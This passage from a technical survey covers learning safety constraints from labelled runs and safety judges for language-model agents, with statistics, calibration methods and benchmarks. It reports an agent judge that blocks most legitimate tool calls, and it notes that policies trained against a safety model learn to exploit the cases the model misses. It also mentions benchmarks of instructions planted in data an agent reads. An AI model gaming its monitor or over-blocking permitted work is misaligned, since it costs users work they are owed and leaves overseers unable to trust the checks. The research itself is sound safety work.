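| Cost-threshold baseline | 33.3% | 26.2 |

These percentages correspond to 20, 15 and 10 runs out of 30. Two equally good methods would differ by five or more runs about 20% of the time, so the lead over RLSF could easily be chance. The animal also fell in a third of the runs with TraCeS, even though the policy's only goal was to satisfy the safety model. The study is evidence that a policy can learn something from 100 human verdicts, but the safe rate was still far below 90%.

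Low, Gong and Kumar add that people may change their standards. If operators become stricter during training, the older labels reflect a rule that no longer applies, but TraCeS keeps mixing them into its training data. Operators could periodically relabel a sample of old runs and discard the old labels if the verdicts have changed.

The environment can change too. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, estimates conditions such as traffic density from recent driving, forecasts how they will change and adjusts the required distance to other vehicles in advance. This substantially reduced collisions in simulated driving. The method starts from a known safety goal, avoiding collisions, so it doesn't help when the operators' standards change.

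### Unsafe patterns missing from the data

A model trained only on safe runs can achieve perfect accuracy on them by calling every run safe. Training data usually contain some violations but may lack the rare and severe ones. If a dangerous pattern occurs in one run in 1,000, a set of 1,000 labelled runs has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. A model that misses every such run loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), a study of systems that steer by camera images, used simulators partly because real-world data rarely include many safety violations.

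Training on cautious behaviour leaves similar gaps. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) considers a robot whose safety critic learns from a policy that only tries to avoid failure. Such a policy may never grasp the bag that the robot is supposed to move. The critic then learns little about whether dragging the bag along the table is safe, which it has to judge once the robot starts working.

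*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a small example of how a cost model can fail during training. The safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, the unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the cost limit is 0. If the unsafe event is missing from the data, the cost model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions, and the policy picks the unsafe one. The Lagrange multiplier keeps rising as real costs come in, but it multiplies a predicted cost difference of zero, so the policy never changes.

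In TraCeS, not even the multiplier would rise, because TraCeS adjusts it using predicted costs. Labeling one of the unsafe runs would reveal the mistake, but TraCeS may not select any of them for labeling if the model is confident. Labeling some randomly chosen runs as well would therefore help. If 10% of the policy's runs are unsafe and missed by the model, a random sample of 20 runs has an 88% chance of including at least one of them, but the chance falls to 2% if only 0.1% are.

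For rarer patterns, somebody has to cause failures deliberately, for instance by blocking a vent or overloading the servers in a simulator. This only helps with failures that people can anticipate.

### Causes far in the past

A safety model can also fail to connect a harm to its cause, even when it has been trained on the right examples. Suppose a robot lays a protective sheet over a carpet at step 10 and pushes a box across it at step 900. To judge the push correctly, the model has to retain information about the sheet for 890 steps.

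At each step, a GRU keeps a fraction $1 - z_t$ of an old entry, where $z_t$ is the update gate. If the gate averages 0.01, less than 1% of the entry is left after 500 steps. Keeping half of it for 1,000 steps requires an average gate below 0.0007. The gradient that would teach the network to keep the entry tends to shrink in the same way as training propagates it back through the run.

There is little direct evidence on how serious this problem is. TraCeS did badly on HalfCheetah with a single label at the end of each run, but the safety rule in that task limits the number of fast steps, so the evidence of a violation is spread over the run. None of the 12 TraCeS tasks has a single early step that makes a much later one harmful, and the longest time window in Low and Kumar's 2024 tasks was 50 steps.

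A designer can test whether a model links harm to a much earlier cause by taking runs with known labels and inserting harmless steps between the two. If the model's predicted label changes once the gap reaches, say, 200 steps, the designer can't trust it with longer gaps. If the designer knows which event matters, the simplest remedy is to record it in the state, for example with a "sheet in place" flag.

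### What a 90% safe rate permits

Even a perfect safety model enforces only the requirement it is given. A required safe rate of 90% permits one unsafe run in ten, which may be acceptable for a room that gets too warm but not for a car. The rate also applies only to the finished policy, not to runs during training.

A policy can meet a safety requirement averaged over all runs and still be certain to fail in the current one. Suppose a vent jams in one run in ten, and the policy always overheats the servers when this happens but is otherwise safe. The policy exactly meets a requirement that 90% of runs be safe, but an operator who sees that the vent has jammed knows that this run will fail.

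Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, propose a stricter requirement, which applies again after everything that can happen. For each history $h$ that ends in state $s_t$ and that the policy can reach,

$$V_c^\pi(h)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t'\ge t}\gamma^{\,t'-t}c(s_{t'},a_{t'})\,\Big|\,h\Big]\le\theta(s_t).$$

The left side is the expected future cost given what has happened so far, with later costs discounted by $\gamma$. The right side is a limit that depends on the current state. A policy can no longer make up for bad runs with good ones, or for a dangerous second half with a harmless first half. The requirement may be impossible to meet if the agent can end up by chance in a state where high costs are unavoidable.

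A policy may need memory even if every cost is Markovian. In an example like Gan and Mandal's, a delivery robot starts in a hospital ward or a warehouse with equal probability, then reaches the same corridor. Hurrying through the corridor earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1. The expected cost must be 0 if the robot started in the ward, but may be up to 1 if it started in the warehouse. A policy that depends only on the current state can never let the robot hurry, so it earns nothing, whereas one that also depends on the starting place can let it hurry after a warehouse start, for an average reward of $\gamma/2$.

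Allowing memory also makes the problem easier to solve. Gan and Mandal prove that finding a memoryless policy that is even approximately optimal is NP-hard. With memory, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time, and that policy violates each limit by at most a small, adjustable amount. Although the number of histories grows exponentially, the policy only has to store two numbers besides the current state, the expected future reward and the expected future cost, which it updates after each step based on what happened.

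The algorithm requires a finite set of states, known transition probabilities and a known cost. A designer who has only labelled runs lacks at least the cost. A learned surrogate could replace it, but its errors would matter more because the model would have to be right after every reachable history instead of on average.

### What 100 test runs establish

A designer can avoid relying on the safety model's estimate by running the finished policy and having somebody judge the results. If a hundred independent runs contain no violation, the designer can be 95% confident only that the policy is unsafe in at most about 3% of runs, because a policy that is unsafe in 3% of runs would complete a hundred without a violation about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$).

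*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) derives such limits for any number of violations. If $k$ of $N$ test runs contain one, the expected unsafe rate is at most $(k+1)/(N+1)$, averaged over all the test sets one might have drawn. For 100 runs without a violation, that is about 1%. A particular test set may have been lucky, and a Beta distribution describes by how much. For 100 runs, it gives these limits at 95% confidence:

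| Violations in 100 runs | Highest plausible unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 6.2% |
| 4 | 8.9% |
| 5 | 10.2% |
| 10 | 16.4% |

To support a claim of 90% safety, a policy can have at most four violations in 100 runs. A policy whose true safety rate is exactly 90% would usually fail this test.

These limits hold under the test conditions for one policy that the designer chose before the test, but not for the best of many tested policies. A policy that is unsafe in 5% of its runs has a 0.6% chance of passing 100 runs without a violation. Among 50 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 26%.

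### Calibrating the model's verdicts

Test runs measure how safe a policy is, but they can't stop a dangerous action. If a safety model has to stop dangerous actions, the designer needs to know how many it lets through. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use conformal prediction. It uses labelled examples that the model didn't train on to turn the model's scores into a threshold with a known error rate.

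*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) applies this to a robot that must not spill anything. For each unsafe trajectory in the calibration data, the method finds the short sequence of actions that caused the spill and records the highest spill probability the model predicted for it. The score is 1 minus this probability, so a high score means the model predicted a low risk of a spill. With 99 unsafe trajectories and a permitted miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. If that score is 0.7, the robot must reject every sequence with a predicted spill probability of 0.3 or more. When a sequence would cause a spill, the robot will then accept it at most 5% of the time.

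*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) also calibrates on violating examples alone, but its classifier judges single observations. It can tell that a server room is hot, but not whether it was already hot one step earlier.

Calibration of this kind takes at least 19 unsafe examples for a miss rate of 5% and at least 99 for a rate of 1%. These are difficult to collect if violations are rare.

A known miss rate would solve the problem of the second term in the bound on unsafe runs. If the model misses at most a share $\alpha$ of the policy's unsafe runs, then

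$$\Pr_\pi(\text{unsafe})\le\frac{\Pr_\pi(\text{flagged})}{1-\alpha},$$

so a policy with 4% flagged runs and $\alpha = 0.05$ would be unsafe in at most 4.2% of runs. But conformal prediction assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that the order in which they arrived makes no difference to their probabilities. Training a policy against the calibrated model breaks this assumption, because the policy then looks for the 5% that the model misses.

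Judging several plans at once weakens the guarantee in a similar way. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) predicts a robot's path and puts a safety margin around it. Its guarantee holds for a typical path but, according to the paper, not simultaneously for all the candidates a planner examines. If a model misses 5% of unsafe plans and a planner considers 100 unsafe plans, about five will pass, and the planner may well choose one of them.

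The guarantee also has to cover the whole trajectory. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) explains that separate guarantees for each step aren't enough, since errors at different steps can be related in any way. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of an error and no run has more than one error, every run has exactly one. *JEPA-Shield* avoids this problem by giving each calibration trajectory a single score, its largest error at any step.

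When conditions drift slowly, the designer can keep renewing the calibration data. Tomashevskiy recalculates the uncertainty of his forecasts from a sliding window of recent episodes. If the policy has changed, the designer should finish training, then collect and label new runs of the final policy and calibrate the model on those. Retraining the policy later, even to fix a minor fault, means labeling new runs again.

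## Are whole trajectories labelled for safety in work on language-model agents?

Yes, since 2024 researchers have published several datasets that label each trajectory of a language-model agent as safe or unsafe. They use these labels mostly to test and train models that judge agents, and much less often to train the agents themselves. A language-model agent completes a task by having a large language model call tools, for example to search files, send messages or make payments. Its trajectory is a transcript of the user's requests, the agent's messages and tool calls, and the tools' replies.

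Suppose a user asks such an agent to check the sums in a private budget file, and later to post a public update on the project. Each step looks harmless, but the agent pastes a paragraph from the budget into the update. Someone who saw only the post couldn't tell that it was harmful without knowing what the agent had read earlier, because the same paragraph would have been fine if it had come from a press release.

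### How researchers collect labelled runs

Yuan, He and colleagues (2024) published *R-Judge*, an early collection of 569 records, 53% of them unsafe. They took most of the records from earlier studies of agent safety, including one in which GPT-4 simulated the tools, and wrote others themselves with help from ChatGPT. Six of the researchers labelled the records and cross-checked the labels. In one unsafe record, a user who is leaving home asks the agent to turn off the electrical devices, and the agent turns off the security cameras too. The records average only 2.6 turns, which leaves little room for harm to occur long after its cause.

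Later collections have longer runs, most of them synthetic. For the 1,000 runs in *ATBench* (2026), Li, Luo and colleagues had a planning program choose a source of risk, a type of failure, a type of harm and a set of tools. Language models then wrote the user's request, the agent's responses and the tools' replies. The runs average nine turns. In some, the agent obtains information or a permission early and misuses it several turns later. The researchers also wrote safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario, so a judge can't rely on the topic alone.

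Five reviewers from the research team checked all 1,000 labels, with two reviewers for each run and a third to settle disagreements. They changed only five of the safe or unsafe labels. This is reassuring, but seeing the existing labels may have made the reviewers less likely to disagree with them.

*AgentDoG* (2026) describes an earlier version with 500 runs. Four language models voted on each label. People then reviewed all 227 runs on which the models disagreed about safety, and a fifth of the other 273. A run counts as unsafe if any of its steps is unsafe, even if the agent later repairs the damage.

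### How often people agree

Studies in which people label the same runs independently give better evidence of how reliable the labels are. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators judged 160 complete runs and gave the same label to 80% of them. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators judged 216 runs and, going by the reported figures, agreed on 210 (97%). The LPS-Bench annotators used a safety criterion written for each case, which may partly explain their higher agreement, but the two studies also used different runs.

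People seem to agree more about safety than about usefulness. The annotators in *AgentBoundary* (2026) scored both from 0 to 3. They gave identical scores 91.5% of the time for the risk of the tool calls, but only 49.6% for how likely the run was to complete its task. This supports asking about safety separately, as Low and his co-authors do.

Annotators can also disagree about whether a single action is safe. For *AURA-Eval* (2026), three annotators judged the safety of 84 actions and agreed unanimously on 70. The researchers dropped four samples from the benchmark because they lacked a clear user request, which left the context ambiguous.

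A run can also be harmless only because the agent failed at the task, as when an agent doesn't leak the budget because it can't find the "post" button. If failed runs counted as safe, an agent could raise its safe rate by getting worse at its tasks. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, has a separate label for incomplete or misdirected actions that do no harm. *SafeHarness* (2026) uses four labels: failed, safe, partially unsafe and fully unsafe. The last two resemble the severity categories in the heating example.

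### How accurately models reproduce the labels

When Yuan and colleagues tested 11 language models on their records, only GPT-4o did clearly better than guessing. It recognised 85% of the unsafe records, but also flagged almost half of the safe ones as unsafe. Models have since improved so much that these records are no longer a hard test. In the *AgentDoG* experiments, Gemini 3 Flash labelled 95% of them correctly.

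The 1,000 newer runs are harder to classify. Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 76.4% for Gemini 3 Flash and 73.7% for GPT-5.4. Calling every run safe would score 50.3%. GPT-5.4 caught 87% of the unsafe runs, but its other scores imply that it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. Newer models may do better.

Training a small model on labelled runs helps, but how much depends on the test. AgentDoG, a 4-billion-parameter classifier trained on synthetic runs, reached 92.8% accuracy on the 500-run version of ATBench, whose runs were generated by the same program as the training data but with different tools. On the newer 1,000-run version, its accuracy was only 64.0%. GPT-5.2 also fell, from 90.0% to 69.0%, so the newer runs are harder in general, but AgentDoG's accuracy fell further.

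In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a small general model on 2,000 new synthetic runs, and its accuracy on R-Judge rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. They take this as evidence that the training carries over to real agents, but the evidence is weakened because many of R-Judge's records are also simulated.

### Whole runs and single steps

A judge of complete runs can only report harm after it has happened. To prevent harm, a judge has to assess a tool call before the agent makes it, given the transcript so far. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares judges on both tasks, using three collections of complete runs and two collections of single tool calls from *ToolSafe* (2026). The table gives average accuracy.

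| Judge | Safety labels used in training | Complete runs | Single tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None specific to agents | 70.5% | 79.3% |
| AgentDoG | Complete runs | 74.1% | 52.5% |
| TS-Guard | Single tool calls | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| StepGuard | Both | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | None specific to agents | 83.0% | 81.3% |

AgentDoG was built by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on complete runs. This training raised accuracy on complete runs by about 4 percentage points but lowered it on single calls by about 27. AgentDoG correctly classified 98.8% of the unsafe calls but only 26.5% of the safe ones, so it would have blocked most of an agent's legitimate actions. This may be because it learned to flag a call as unsafe whenever the transcript contains any sign of danger, such as a malicious instruction on a web page, even when the call ignores that instruction.

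Differences between the two columns are less informative because the examples differ. The scores also depend on the test setup. Zheng and colleagues measured 65.9% accuracy for GPT-5.4 on ATBench, about 8 points below the figure Li and colleagues report.

StepGuard's training data make it easier to tell which step is harmful. Zheng and colleagues generate an unsafe run, keep everything before its first unsafe action, and then write two safe continuations. In one, the agent refuses the risky action. In the other, it notices the risk and finishes the task another way. All three runs start identically, so their labels differ because of what happens from that action onwards. They also add a harmless run that uses the same tools, so that the judge doesn't learn to treat a tool as dangerous in itself.

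Adding labels on prefixes also raised average accuracy on complete runs from 80.4% to 83.8%, with the same number of training examples. TraCeS, too, generally did better with intermediate labels.

In use, StepGuard checks each call before the agent makes it, like a shield but without its guarantee. On two benchmarks where attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads, it reduced the attacks' success rate by 77% on average, while the share of legitimate tasks completed fell by 2.8 percentage points. On a third benchmark, which includes openly harmful requests, it cut the score for malicious behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but the completion rate for harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%.

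### Training an agent on one verdict per run

Few studies train the agent itself on safety verdicts for complete runs. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) comes closest. Its automated evaluators give each run a single reward that covers safe tool use, appropriate refusals and resistance to misleading tool replies. The agent learns with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several runs of the same task and needs no critic.

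GRPO applies one weight to everything the agent wrote in a run, without identifying the harmful step. The weight is the run's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four runs all begin by reading the budget file, and only the fourth leaks it. If a safe run gets a reward of 1 and an unsafe run gets 0, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The three safe runs each get a weight of 0.58, and the leaking run gets −1.73. The update therefore discourages reading the file in the fourth run as strongly as posting its contents. But the other three runs encourage the same reading step with a total weight of 1.73, so the effects on reading roughly cancel and the agent learns to avoid the leak.

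This works less well when runs differ in many steps, as with the 2023 planner's score-function estimator. It also works less well when unsafe runs are rare. If 1% of runs are unsafe and the algorithm compares eight at a time, about 92% of the groups contain no unsafe run. The safety verdicts within each of these groups are all the same, so the agent learns nothing from them. Per-step credit like that in TraCeS would help when runs differ in many steps, but not when unsafe runs are rare.

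The training also does not require a minimum safety rate. It maximises an average reward in which safety is one component, so a gain elsewhere can make up for a loss of safety. Language models have been trained under constraints, but for other purposes. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats text generation as a constrained Markov decision process with costs that add up over the words, and learns the constraints from example trajectories, but it addresses harmful text rather than tool use. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) enforces a strict limit on each whole trajectory and applies this to the length of a model's reasoning. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) trains agents to be cheap and reliable.

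A designer could combine these ideas by training a judge on labelled prefixes, using the drop in its safety estimate after each tool call as that call's cost, and adjusting a Lagrange multiplier until enough runs are safe. Little or no published work seems to do this for agents that use tools. The agent would also have an incentive to exploit the judge's mistakes, and there would be many with judges that are wrong about a quarter of the runs in ATBench.

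### What carries over from control tasks

A language-model agent has less trouble with memory than a heating controller does, because its input normally includes the transcript so far. If the full transcript is the state, any rule about its contents is Markovian, and neither the agent nor the judge needs a separate summary vector.

Having the history in the input doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Li and colleagues tested judges on a subset of runs in which an early event causes harm much later. GPT-5.4 classified 96% of these correctly, but Qwen3.5-4B only 6%. The subset probably contains only unsafe runs, because a judge that calls almost everything safe scored 0% on it. This result shows that GPT-5.4 can recognise delayed harm, but not that it can distinguish these runs from harmless ones. The early event may also be missing from the input if a program shortens a long transcript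 to make it fit.

Some relevant facts never appear in the transcript. For example, it may not show whether the budget was confidential or who could read the channel where the agent posted it. More memory doesn't supply these missing facts, just as it wouldn't help a car whose state leaves out pedestrians.

Unsafe behaviour is also harder to define here than in the control experiments, where a program usually applied a fixed rule. If the user had told the agent to include the budget figures in the update, many people would consider the post acceptable. Yuan and colleagues, however, label a run unsafe if the agent takes a risky action without asking for confirmation, even if the user requested that action. Researchers also treat failed attempts differently. The instructions for the judge in *LCO* (2026) include attempts that failed or were blocked, whereas the reviewers for *AgentDoG* looked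 for observable evidence and not just intent. A judge trained on one collection may therefore appear to make mistakes on another simply because the rules differ.

Disagreement between annotators also affects the required safe rate. If two annotators disagree about 20% of an agent's runs, as in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, the safe rates they measure can differ by up to 20 percentage points, and testing more runs won't remove the difference. Before collecting labels, a designer should write down which actions need permission and what counts as giving it. Some of these rules may then not need a learned judge. For example, if files are marked "private", a program can check that after opening one, the agent never posts without the user's approval.
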